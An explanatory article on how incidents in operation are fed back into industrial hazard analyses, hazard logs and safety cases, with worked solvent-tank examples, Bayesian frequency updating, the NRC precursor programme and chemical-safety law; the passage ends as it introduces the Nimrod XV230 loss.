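# How incidents in operation are fed back into hazard analyses and safety cases, and what confidentiality does to that feedback

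## What are hazard analyses and safety cases, and why do they need operating experience?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers analyze chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and weapons this way, usually while the system exists only as drawings. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it draws much of its material from the hazard analysis. Once the system is running, it will have incidents, including some that no analyst foresaw. Operating experience is what people learn from running a system, above all from its incidents and those of similar systems. It can help later analysts only if it reaches them, and the companies and agencies that hold the records often keep them confidential.

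### HAZOP, with one row worked through

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, was itself a response to operating experience, most of it expensive. It grew out of work in the 1960s at ICI (Imperial Chemical Industries), a British chemical company that was scaling up its plants quickly and running some of them badly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. In 1964 one ICI division applied method study, a technique for questioning each step of a piece of work, to the design of a new phenol plant. It tested the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the Chemical Industries Association published the first industry guide in 1977.

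The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the procedure. A team of about five to eight people, with a chair who is independent of the operator, works through the piping diagram one line at a time. The designer explains what should happen in the line. The chair then combines a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", with a parameter such as flow, pressure or temperature. Each sensible pair describes a deviation from the design. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards already exist and whether they are enough. A safeguard is any equipment, software or procedure that the team credits with stopping the sequence or limiting the harm.

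Suppose that a tank stores a flammable solvent. A pump fills it through an inlet line, a flow controller sets the valve on that line, and an operator watches the level on a gauge. For the inlet line, "more" and "flow" might give this row:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | A fault in the flow controller opens the inlet valve too far | The tank fills faster than planned and overflows; solvent collects on the ground and may ignite | The operator watches the level gauge | Instrument engineer to fit a high-level alarm that does not depend on the gauge |

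The alarm has to be independent because otherwise a single broken gauge would both mislead the operator and silence the alarm. The Department gives a similar example from a fictional refinery. A flow controller fault lets too much liquid into a distillation column, and the level rises until the column stops working. The safeguard box is empty, so the team asks a named engineer for an independent high-flow alarm.

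A row like this describes one scenario, a path from a cause, through safeguards that fail or are absent, to a harmful consequence. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to record safeguards even where they recommend no further action, so that nobody later removes one out of ignorance. The cause column deserves the most suspicion because it can include only what somebody in the room thought of, and people think most readily of faults they have seen or read about.

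### FMEA and STPA on the same tank

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing each component of the tank system, then works out how it can fail and what effect each failure would have. The level gauge, for instance, can stick at half full, so that the operator sees a safe level while the tank fills to the brim. The New South Wales Department of Planning considers the method good at finding single failures that matter but poor at finding combinations, such as a stuck gauge and a failed alarm at the same time. FMEA also requires the analyst to know how parts fail. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014; I&C is instrumentation and control) points out that for hardware this knowledge comes from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions. For software, the failure modes are generally unknown, and the analyst has to rely on the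 experience of software experts.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard when a person, program or organisation gives or withholds them in particular circumstances. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. Next she looks for unsafe control actions on that drawing, and finally she works out scenarios that could produce them. Teikari lists four types: a necessary command is missing, a harmful one is given, a command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. On the tank, the missing command could be "close the inlet valve" when the tank is nearly full. Perhaps the day shift put the valve under manual control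 for a test and did not tell the night shift, who assume that the controller will close it. The tank overflows although the gauge, the valve and the controller all work. FMEA has no obvious line for that scenario, but a HAZOP team could find it if someone thought of the shift change.

Accidents of this kind are the main argument for STPA. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop, and the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and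 the reactor exploded even though the protection devices had worked as designed. Leveson is not a neutral judge of STPA, since she co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist.

### The hazard log and the safety case

A large plant may need thousands of such rows, and its owners need a hazard log to track them. The log is a single, maintained list of the system's identified hazards, their safeguards and their status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) tells projects to open the log as early as possible and keep it for the system's whole life. Nobody should delete an entry. If a hazard no longer matters, the administrator closes its entry and states why. Projects should update the log when an analyst identifies a hazard, when there is new information about an old one, and when a relevant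 incident occurs.

In the tank's log, the entry for overflow would refer to the HAZOP row, name the engineer responsible for the alarm and stay open until the alarm was in place. The ministry wants the log to cover anything that could conceivably happen, whether or not it has happened before. *The Hazard Log*, a textbook chapter, also recommends including hazards that seem incredible, because one of the worst things to hear after an accident is that nobody had thought it possible.

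The safety case builds on this material. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case for a tank of solvent in a mild climate therefore does not cover the same tank with other contents or in hard frost.

For the tank, the top claim might be that filling it exposes nobody to an intolerable risk. The argument would be roughly that the team looked for every credible way the tank could overflow, that each one it found has a safeguard, and that the remaining risk is as low as is reasonably practicable. In British practice, this means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. HAZOP sheets, alarm tests and training records would serve as evidence.

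The UK Ministry of Defence calls the hazard log the primary source of the safety case's arguments. If the log omits a cause of overflow, the safety case still looks just as convincing. A reviewer can check that every listed hazard has a safeguard, and check the evidence for each safeguard, without finding a hazard that nobody listed. An incident may be the first thing to reveal it. The Ministry therefore expects safety case reports for systems in service to include data on how often safety-relevant events occur and on any remedial action.

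### Incidents, near misses and accidents

Official definitions of "accident" and "incident" vary. *Investigating accidents and incidents*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines an accident as an event that results in injury or ill health, and uses "incident" only for near misses and dangerous conditions. The Government of Jersey's *Health and Safety* standard counts accidents as one kind of incident.

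The umbrella sense of "incident" fits feedback better, since the same cause can lead to a fire on one day and to nothing on another. An incident is any unwanted event in operation or testing. It is a near miss if it could have done harm but did not, and an accident if it did. Suppose the solvent passes the alarm level and the alarm stays silent, but the operator happens to glance at the gauge and stops the pump. This is a near miss, but if she had looked a few minutes later, the same alarm failure might have led to an accident. An incident record is the stored account of one incident, with its circumstances, its causes and the corrective actions that followed.

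### What operation adds to imagination

Before a system runs, its analysts can draw only on their imagination and the history of other systems. The guides differ in how firmly they recommend using that history. The New South Wales Department of Planning says that a team "could" consider past incidents if a similar plant has run elsewhere. Crawley wants every team to review accident databases before the study begins, and complains that projects allow too little time for reviewing past incidents.

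Crawley also describes a case that shows how hindsight helps. One of two linked water tanks on an offshore platform had collapsed. The investigators considered various sequences of overfilling and siphoning, and rejected them all. They then ran a HAZOP on the drawings, and one guide word led a team member to the answer. Water had gathered in the sloping vent line and briefly sealed it, so a vacuum formed and crushed the tank. Crawley thinks a HAZOP would probably not have found this in advance, although the drawings showed the slope. The investigators had the same method and kind of drawings as any design team, but they also knew that a tank had collapsed, so they knew what to look for.

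Designers and operators at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. A team that holds such a belief has no reason to list a runaway reaction as a scenario, whichever hazard analysis method it uses. According to Leveson, the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. The experience the designers needed therefore existed within their own company, but Leveson asks whether those incidents ever entered Shell's safety information system and whether the designers looked there.

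An analyst at another company is at a disadvantage, because many incident records are confidential. Their owners may fear lawsuits, for example, or want to protect the people who reported the incidents. The UK Ministry of Defence warns its projects that a hazard log could come up in legal proceedings. Under its rules, the log is open to project staff, safety auditors and regulators. That is sensible for running one project safely, but the access doesn't extend to someone designing a similar system elsewhere.

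### The feedback loop

The nuclear industry treats feeding back operating experience as a separate task, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a safety guide on it, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*. The agency's announcement, *New Publication Provides Guidance on Operating Experience Programmes to Improve Safety*, describes a process in which organisations judge how serious each problem is, set priorities, track each problem until it is corrected, and use the lessons. A draft IAEA guide (2025) quotes a wider requirement that regulators must arrange for experience, including that of other states, to be analysed and for others to receive and use the lessons. In simplified form, the feedback loop has five steps and can fail at any of them. The silent alarm on the solvent tank can serve as an example.

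1. The event happens and somebody recognises it as an incident. The loop ends here if the operator stops the pump and thinks no more of it, or if she expects trouble for reporting it. At the Texas City refinery, the site of a major explosion, cultural assessments found that managers discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward, as Leveson recounts.
2. Someone makes a record. "Alarm failed, alarm replaced" is a record of sorts, but it gives a later reader no cause to work with.
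3. Someone draws a lesson that holds beyond this one tank, for instance that this type of alarm sticks if nobody tests it for a year. One tank may never provide enough evidence for that. Ten tanks might, but only for a person who can see the records of all ten, and confidentiality can prevent that.
4. Analysts change the analysis. They add the new cause to the HAZOP row, reopen the entry in the hazard log and revise the safety case where it relied on the alarm. In Britain the link between an investigation and the employer's risk assessments is a legal duty, according to HSE. The step fails if the lesson does not reach the people who maintain the analysis, or if they decide that it does not apply to their plant. An analyst elsewhere may never hear of it.
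5. The owner changes the system, perhaps with a monthly alarm test or a second alarm of a different make. An action can also stay on paper: Crawley sees some evidence that companies regard HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions that come out of it. If the owner does make the change, the altered tank goes back into service, and the alteration may bring a hazard of its own.

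## How does an incident change a hazard analysis?

After the near miss on the solvent tank, the HAZOP worksheet still lists the alarm that didn't sound as a safeguard. The entry stays wrong until somebody compares the incident with the analysis and corrects it. The fullest published procedure for dealing with incidents is SSG-50, the IAEA's 2018 guide on operating experience. It covers reactors, fuel factories and most other nuclear installations, but little in it is specific to them. It excludes security incidents, and each state can choose whether to adopt its recommendations.

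### Report, screening and investigation

The IAEA wants staff to report not only accidents but also near misses, minor faults, contradictory documents and situations in which somebody is likely to make a mistake. Anybody on site should be able to file a report, anonymously if they prefer, and managers should respond to the people who do. The operator tells the regulator about the more serious incidents, first in a short preliminary report and later in a main report on causes and corrective actions. The IAEA also thinks regulators should hear about any defect in the safety analysis that put or could have put the plant in a condition nobody had analysed, even if nothing leaked or broke.

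A screening team decides how serious each report is and how much work it deserves. The IAEA recommends that the team include people who understand human and organisational factors as well as engineers, and that they consider what could have happened as well as what did. An alarm that failed to sound can therefore rank high even though no solvent left the tank. Incidents at other sites go through the same screening. The IAEA warns operators not to dismiss one merely because the other plant has a different design, since similar working practices may be enough to cause a similar incident. If the team decides that an important incident elsewhere does not apply, it should record why, because the reason may later stop being valid. For example, a plant that dismissed an incident because it used a different catalyst should reconsider that decision when it changes catalyst.

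The IAEA recommends a formal root cause analysis after an incident that had, or could have had, severe consequences. The team should be independent enough of line management to criticise it. After a moderate incident, finding and correcting the apparent causes is enough. The full analysis should set out the sequence of events, the technical, human and organisational causes, and what could have happened. The investigators should also look for earlier incidents of the same kind. If they find one at their own plant, they need to explain why the last correction did not work.

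Some problems show up only in a series of small incidents. *Developing a Major Hazards Learning Culture* (Beale, 2004) describes one such problem at the Bradford site of the chemical company Ciba. The site had to give up its reliable asbestos gaskets, and it chose replacements area by area with help from suppliers and its own chemists. Very few of the new gaskets leaked at first. Later, small leaks became more common on plants with harsh conditions, because the new material was sensitive to poor fitting and some chemicals soaked into it. A single leak would hardly have made anyone question the choice of gasket. The IAEA recommends coding every report by equipment, cause and consequence so that people can search for such patterns.

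### Finding the incident in the analysis

SSG-50 has no separate step between investigation and corrective action for finding the incident in the hazard analysis. Operators still need one, because they can't report a condition as unanalysed without checking what the analysis contains. The team can follow the layout of a HAZOP worksheet, dividing the sequence of events from the investigation into a cause, a consequence, and the safeguards that worked or failed, and then looking for a row that fits. This may take some searching, because an overfilled tank could appear under "more flow" on the inlet line, "less flow" on the outlet line or "more level" in the tank.

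If there is no such row, the team would like to know whether the original analysts discussed the deviation and saw no hazard in it, or never discussed it. They cannot tell from a worksheet that lists only problems. *The Good, and Bad, carrying out retrospective HAZOP studies* (Younes, 2016) describes HAZOPs that the engineering company ABB led on a gas terminal and three offshore installations that were already running. The teams recorded every deviation they considered, including those where they found nothing to report. With such a record, a later reader can tell whether the analysts overlooked a deviation or misjudged it.

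The comparison can have four results, and each calls for a different correction.

| Result | On the solvent tank | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is absent | Nobody considered that solvent could flow back into the tank from another line | Add the scenario, decide on safeguards, and look for others that the same oversight could have hidden |
| The scenario is present, but a safeguard did not work as the team had assumed | The worksheet relies on the alarm, but the alarm had stuck | Give the alarm less credit or none until somebody has fixed and tested it, and review other rows that rely on alarms of this type |
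| The scenario is present, but the team rated it too unlikely or too mild | The team expected an overflow once in 1,000 years, and there have been two in ten years | Change the rating, ask whether the safeguards are still sufficient, and review other ratings by the same method |
| The team recommended an action, but nobody carried it out | The worksheet asks for an alarm that nobody fitted | Fit the alarm, find out why the action stayed open, and check the other open actions |

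One incident can produce several of these results. For instance, if the alarm stuck, the team probably also underestimated how often the tank would overflow.

When an incident reveals a scenario missing from the hazard analysis, analysts may need to do more than add a row for it. At Moerdijk, adding a runaway reaction to the analysis of that one reactor would not have corrected anything else the analysts had based on the designers' mistaken belief about the catalyst.

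When safeguards fail, the change to the hazard analysis depends largely on why they failed. In 2003 the level transmitter on a storage tank at Ciba's Bradford site stuck at half full. The operators expected that level, so they noticed nothing wrong, and they did not know that liquid was entering from a recycle line. An independent high-level switch tripped and then reset itself. The investigators concluded that the two instruments had failed for different reasons, and Beale describes such double failures as relatively rare. If the instruments had failed from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, an analyst could no longer have treated them as independent safeguards. Because the causes differed, the analyst could keep the assumption of independence, but had reason to question the reliability of each instrument and the operators' knowledge of what fed the tank.

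Analysts at Idemitsu's Hokkaido refinery in Japan had identified a hazard but may have misjudged its risk. The refinery had carried out HAZOPs since 2003, and the worksheets already listed the hazard involved in a 2019 incident. Iida, who works for the company, writes in *The Method of Reviewing HAZOP Worksheet with Risk Evaluation* (2021) that the risk evaluation "might not have been right". A higher rating might not have prevented the incident, but anyone who only counted the hazards found would have considered this one a success for HAZOP. The refinery worked with expert engineers from headquarters to develop a way of reviewing its worksheets. The reviewers found most of the safeguards adequate, but some needed strengthening. According to Idemitsu's *Hokkaido Refinery* web page, an outside body that assessed the refinery in January 2020 praised its process safety design but also gave advice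 on standards for process risk assessment.

Ordinary quality checks can easily miss a rating that is too low. In the studies that Younes describes, the team judged by discussion how often the worst reasonably foreseeable consequence would occur with the safeguards in place, because a full calculation for every scenario would have slowed the study too much. Peer reviewers then checked the scenarios rated "significant" and some of those rated "medium", and they removed most or all of the ratings in the intolerable range. Younes attributes the high original scores to caution. That may be correct, but a review that concentrates on the highest ratings will mostly find scores that are too high. A scenario that the team had wrongly rated "low" would not have reached the reviewers, and an incident might be the first sign of the mistake.

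Actions can stay open simply because there are so many of them. The study of the gas terminal alone produced 1,680 recommendations. They ranged from correcting a drawing to carrying out major further studies, so whoever manages such a list has to make sure the urgent items are not overlooked among the trivial ones.

### Correction and the check of similar equipment

The operator still has to change the plant, because changing the worksheet does not make the tank safer. The IAEA recommends that each change to the plant have an accountable manager who helped develop it, a priority based on safety, and someone to track it until it is complete. If the change will take a long time, the operator should consider interim measures. On the solvent tank, a second person could watch the gauge during filling until the new alarm arrives. Managers should also review all the major unfinished actions together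 from time to time and ask whether the plant is still safe enough to run, because ten overdue actions may each look tolerable but together leave the plant in a state that nobody would have approved. Only senior management should be able to postpone or cancel a major action, and someone should check whether each major action worked once it is complete.

Corrective work can itself cause incidents. Beale reports that about half of the larger leaks at Ciba's Bradford site between 2000 and 2003 involved errors in carrying out planned safety improvements. Making these improvements required opening up the plant, which was risky. A correction therefore needs its own hazard analysis, covering both the installation work and the finished design.

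The last step is to look for similar problems elsewhere, and the IAEA distinguishes two searches. In the search for the "extent of condition", investigators look for other places where the same fault exists. For the tank, they would test every other alarm of the same make. In the search for the "extent of cause", they look for what else the underlying cause could affect. If the alarm had stuck because nobody put it on the test schedule when it was new, they would look for other equipment missing from the schedule, which might include a fire pump or a gas detector. This second search takes more work, but it can find problems that look nothing like the original incident.

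Companies sometimes search for hazards on a large scale after an incident. *Learning from procedure based HAZOP* (Iguchi and Shibuya, 2020) describes how the Japanese refiner JXTG responded to an incident by reviewing the operating procedures of more than 30 process units, or running HAZOPs on them, in the first half of 2019. In one type of session, the teams looked for steps where an operator's mistake could have severe consequences. In another, they applied guide words and a checklist.

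If the safety case relied on the row that has changed, its argument needs revision too.

### How one incident changes an estimated frequency

A team that has estimated that a tank will overflow once in 1,000 years cannot conclude from a single overflow that the estimate was wrong. Among 1,000 similar tanks, about one should overflow each year. The team needs a way to decide how much one incident should change the estimate.

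Bayesian updating is the usual method. The analyst expresses what she believed before the incident as a probability distribution, the prior, and combines it with the new data. For the frequency of rare events, a gamma distribution is convenient. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and an amount of experience *b*, measured here in plant-years (one plant running for one year is one plant-year). Its mean is *a*/*b*. Roughly speaking, the analyst's belief carries as much weight as if she had seen *a* events in *b* plant-years. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, and she now observes *n* events in *T* further plant-years, the new mean is

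(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *T*).

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 500 plant-years, so the mean is 0.001 a year, or one overflow in 1,000 years. If one overflow then occurs in 200 further plant-years, the new mean is 1.5/700, or about 0.0021 a year, which is about one overflow in 470 years. The new data alone would give 1/200, or 0.005 a year, but one event is little evidence, so the result lies between that figure and the old estimate.

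The range of plausible values changes even more than the mean. The analyst's 90 per cent interval was about 0.000004 to 0.0038 a year before the overflow and is about 0.00025 to 0.0056 after it. The incident has made the very low values implausible, and someone would need those values to argue that an overflow was practically impossible.

The calculation needs the number of plant-years because the same incident can point in either direction:

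| Plant-years in which one overflow occurred | New estimate per year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0029 |
| 200 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| 2,000 | 0.0006 |

If there is one overflow in 1,000 plant-years, as the analyst expected, her estimate does not change. If there is one in 2,000, her estimate falls despite the accident, because she expected more. Plant-years without an overflow also lower the estimate, and 200 of them would have reduced the mean to about 0.0007. She therefore cannot use an accident report to update a frequency unless she also knows how many similar plants were running, and for how long. She should also choose the period without regard to the incident. If she starts counting in the year of the overflow because the overflow caught her attention, her estimate will be too high.

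With near misses, the number of events is just as uncertain as the number of plant-years. Beale converted near-miss reports from Ciba's Bradford site into frequencies per plant-year to compare them with the figures used in risk assessments. The site had about 20 plants and recorded 11 failures of instruments or control systems in 2001 and 60 in 2002, or roughly 0.6 and 3 per plant-year. Beale attributes the increase to staff starting to use a new reporting database, so it should not be read as a fivefold drop in reliability. The total number of records rose from 414 in 2001 to 2,208 in 2003, and he declined to compare the years directly. A large proportion of the near-miss reports also came from two production areas and the warehouses, which together made up about 30 per cent of the site's operations, so dividing by all 20 plants probably gives too low a frequency. Serious accidents are less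 prone to this problem because people can hardly fail to notice them.

### How close an event came to core damage

The worst accidents are so rare that there are almost none to count. A nuclear plant could run for decades with serious weaknesses and never suffer core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also calculates how close lesser events came to core damage. It has done this since 1979 through the programme described on its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page. A precursor is an event that could have been an early part of a core damage accident.

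NRC staff read all the event reports that US nuclear plants must submit and select those that could be precursors. They then assess each event with a risk model of the plant. The model contains the probability that each important pump, generator or operator action fails, and shows which combinations of failures lead to core damage. For many cases of faulty equipment, the NRC has already done the calculation as part of its inspections, and the programme uses that result.

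After an event that demands a response, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts treat the event and any equipment failures that followed as certain in the model. Everything else keeps its usual probability of failure. They then use the model to calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In a much simplified example with invented figures, a plant has lost grid power and one of its two diesel generators has not started. If the second generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, and the operators would then fail to keep the core cool by other means once in 100 cases, the conditional probability is 1/50 × 1/100, or 2 in 10,000.

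In other cases, equipment is out of order but nothing happens that requires it. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The longer the fault lasts, the larger the increase. According to an NRC list of precursors from 2024, an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant was out of order for 96 days because of a failed electrical part, and one at FitzPatrick for 195 days because of an oil leak. Suppose the missing generator raises the frequency of core damage from 20 to 40 in a million per year (again, invented figures). Over 96 days, the increase in probability is 20 × 96/365, or about 5 in a million. The NRC put both plants in its "white" category, for increases of between 1 and 10 in a million.

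For faulty equipment, the NRC counts an increase of 1 in a million or more in the probability of core damage as a precursor. The threshold can be higher for events that demand a response, which must be at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the reactor's normal feedwater and condenser cooling with all the safety equipment intact. This rule has excluded ordinary reactor shutdowns since 1988. A precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 or more and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the significant ones feed into reports to Congress. The programme is still running, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

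The same reasoning applies to the solvent tank. After the alarm failed, only the operator's glance at the gauge prevented an overflow. If she would have looked in time on nine occasions out of ten, the chance of an overflow was one in ten. That estimate gives her managers more information than a note that no solvent escaped.

However, the calculation includes only the paths to core damage that the modellers thought of, so an event that went some way along a path they missed will look harmless. The NRC lists feedback to improve its plant models among the programme's aims. If an event does not fit the model, someone should therefore change the model before anyone relies on the result.

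### What operators must do by law

The main federal rule for US plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (current text in eCFR). Employers must analyse the hazards of each process by HAZOP, FMEA or another suitable method, and the analysis must address any previous incident "which had a likely potential for catastrophic consequences in the workplace". A team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years so that it still matches the process. Employers must also begin investigating any incident that led, or could reasonably have led, to a catastrophic release within 48 hours of the incident. They must resolve the findings and document what they did.

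The rule does not expressly require an employer to reopen the hazard analysis after an incident. An employer could respond to an investigation by fitting a new alarm and leave the worksheet unchanged until the next revalidation, perhaps four years later. The wording also does not make clear whether an incident at another company's plant counts as a "previous incident". Employers must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process, but investigation reports for only five years. The team at the next revalidation should normally still have the report. Ten years after the incident, the report may be gone, and any remaining record may depend on whether someone noted the incident in the analysis.

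Revalidation gives a team a good opportunity to use old incidents, but it can take a lot of time. Younes describes four studies of running installations that took 279 days of meetings in all. The owner gave the teams the incident history beforehand, and they used it in making their recommendations. An employer could presumably satisfy the US rule with a much shorter review, since the rule does not specify how deeply the team must examine each incident.

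In Europe the corresponding law is Seveso III, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must write a safety report demonstrating that they have identified the possible major-accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. Annex II requires a review of past accidents and incidents "with the same substances and processes used", along with the lessons and the specific measures taken to prevent such accidents.

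This wording is broader than the American one because it refers to substances and processes rather than to a workplace. An operator that stores a solvent can hardly ignore a fire at another company's tank of the same solvent. The operator also has to connect each lesson with a measure, which makes it harder to list accidents merely as a formality. But Annex II does not specify where the operator should look for past incidents or how many are enough. It also does not require a calculated frequency, since the operator may instead describe the conditions under which a scenario occurs.

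For medical devices, manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management. It is voluntary, but regulators in the EU and the US recognise it, so few manufacturers can ignore it. Under the 2019 edition, a manufacturer must actively collect information about a device after it goes on sale, including information from users and public information about similar devices. It must then check whether the information reveals an unrecognised hazard or shows that a risk it had accepted is no longer acceptable. If so, it must review its risk management file, decide whether to reassess the risks, and consider what to do about the devices already in use. This comes closer than the US chemical rule or Seveso III to requiring a comparison of the incident with the hazard analysis. The manufacturer still sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, though, so two companies with the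 same complaint about the same kind of pump could reach different conclusions.

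## How does an incident change a safety case?

Correcting the hazard analysis worksheet does not update the safety case, whichever of the four results came from comparing the incident with the analysis. The safety argument may have relied on the faulty row in several places, or assumed something that no row mentions. An incident can be evidence against one particular step in the argument, and the operator then has to work out what the remaining steps still support.

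### A claim, two pieces of evidence and an assumption

Suppose that pipes carry solvent from the tank to a workshop, and that gas detectors along the pipes sound an alarm when they meet solvent vapour. The safety case includes this small argument:

- Claim: the detectors pick up any leak before it can ignite.
- First piece of evidence: in yearly tests, every detector sounded within ten seconds of meeting vapour too thin to burn.
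- Second piece of evidence: in trials with a harmless gas, the gas always reached a detector at least two minutes before it reached anything hot enough to ignite solvent.
- Assumption: the detectors cover every pipe run.

A cleaner smells solvent behind a partition wall. A joint is dripping on a branch line that contractors added two years ago, and there is no detector near it, but nothing ignites. Both pieces of evidence are still true, but the claim that the detectors would pick up every leak is false, because they missed this one. The assumption was correct until the contractors fitted the branch line.

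Another kind of leak would have undermined a different part of the argument. If there had been a detector beside the joint and it had stayed silent, the yearly tests would be a poor guide to how detectors perform in service, and every other claim that relies on those tests would be in doubt. If the alarm had sounded only after the vapour reached a hot motor, the fault would lie in the gas trials. Because the engineers wrote the argument out, investigators can see which part failed and what else depends on it.

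A wrong assumption in a safety case can matter more than the test results. Suppose the pipes leak once in ten years on average, a leak is equally likely at any point, and the detectors pick up 99 per cent of the leaks within their reach. If the detectors cover all the pipes, they will miss a leak about once in 1,000 years. If a tenth of the pipework has no detectors, they will miss 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 of all leaks, or about one leak every 92 years. Detectors that pick up 99.9 per cent would only improve this to one every 99 years. A reviewer who checked only the detectors' test results would therefore overlook the main reason leaks are missed, which is the pipework without detectors.

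### Repair, restrict or stop

The operator can repair the system so that the claim is true again, in this case by fitting detectors on the branch line and repeating the gas trials there, since air may move differently behind a partition. But the next extension could make the assumption false again unless the operator also changes the procedure for altering pipes, for instance by requiring an engineer to check detector coverage before solvent enters a new line.

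Until the repair is finished, the operator can narrow the claim to "The detectors pick up any leak before it can ignite, except on the branch line." This is true, but it no longer shows that the whole site is safe. The operator therefore has to drain the branch line or argue separately that it is safe, perhaps because a worker patrols it with a portable detector. If only the wording changes and solvent keeps flowing there, the hazard remains but the safety case no longer covers it.

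Sometimes the right response is to withdraw permission to operate. If the branch line doesn't appear on the drawings, there may be other unrecorded lines, and the operator can't write an exception for pipes nobody knows about. Stopping also carries risks, because the plant will have to start up again, and the Moerdijk reactor exploded while operators were warming it after a stop. Projects also tend to assume that a safety case will end in approval. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) procedure does provide for other outcomes, with sections on assumptions, caveats and a case that shows the system is not safe enough.

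### How operators can notice a contradiction

In the example, the operator found the leak because a cleaner happened to smell it. Operators can rely less on luck by using safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are central to UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least lacks support, and somebody has to respond. For the assumption about coverage, the operator could count the leaks that people find before any detector sounds, and respond to the first. Counting the metres of pipe fitted since the last survey of the detectors would be better, because it would have given a warning two years before the leak.

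The total number of leaks a year would be a poor indicator for this assumption, because it could fall even as a new line without detectors went into service. Leveson similarly criticizes the process industries for commonly using leaks as a warning sign, since leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. She proposes basing indicators on the assumptions behind the design, because she thinks most accidents follow a change that makes one of those assumptions untrue. This works only if the hazard analysis has identified the assumption.

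If a claim involves a percentage, the threshold for reopening it has to allow for chance. Suppose the claim is that detectors pick up 99 per cent of the leaks within their reach, and 20 such leaks occur. If the claim is true, the detectors still have an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one, so a single miss proves little. The chance of two or more misses is below 2 per cent, so two misses would be a good reason to reopen the claim. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, since detectors that pick up only 90 per cent of leaks would still detect all 20 about one time in eight.

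Some researchers want to go further and keep the whole argument under revision. Denney, Pai and Habli's *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) proposes doing this throughout a system's life, by rechecking the engineers' design assumptions while the system is running, and gives an example from aviation. On a site with a few pipes, an engineer could do this by hand once a month. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* covers systems that reconfigure themselves during operation, where the revision would have to be at least partly automatic. It combines dynamic safety cases with modular ones, which are made of separate but connected parts.

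*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a very different, traditional view. In this view, engineers write the argument at the design stage to get the system approved, and they should rarely have to update it. It holds that if operation forces a change, the argument was invalid to begin with. That is often correct, but the branch line is an exception because the original assumption was true at the time. Using this view as a working rule makes every update an admission of error, which gives people a reason to avoid updating the argument.

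Nuclear operators in many countries also carry out periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years. These reviews compare the whole plant with current standards and examine, among other things, how it has aged, its own incidents and experience from other plants. They can catch slow changes that no single incident reveals. But if contractors had fitted the branch line just after a review, it could have gone unexamined for almost ten years. Operators therefore still have to reconsider the safety case after individual incidents.

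It is hard to say how well these arrangements work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, note that proponents have justified safety cases by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments. The arrangements for keeping safety cases up to date rest largely on the same kinds of argument. Dynamic safety cases have almost no record to judge. They were proposed in 2015, and eight years later Denney and colleagues still described the extension of safety cases to operational updates as ongoing work. SPIs could in principle provide better evidence, because an operator can record when each one crossed its threshold and what changed as a result. Periodic reviews have a longer history and do lead operators to alter plants, but we don't know how many accidents the alterations prevented. The United States relies on continuous oversight instead of requiring such reviews, but comparing American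 and European accident rates would settle little, because severe accidents are so rare and the reactors differ in many other ways.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an aircraft whose owners already had records of relevant incidents. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave.

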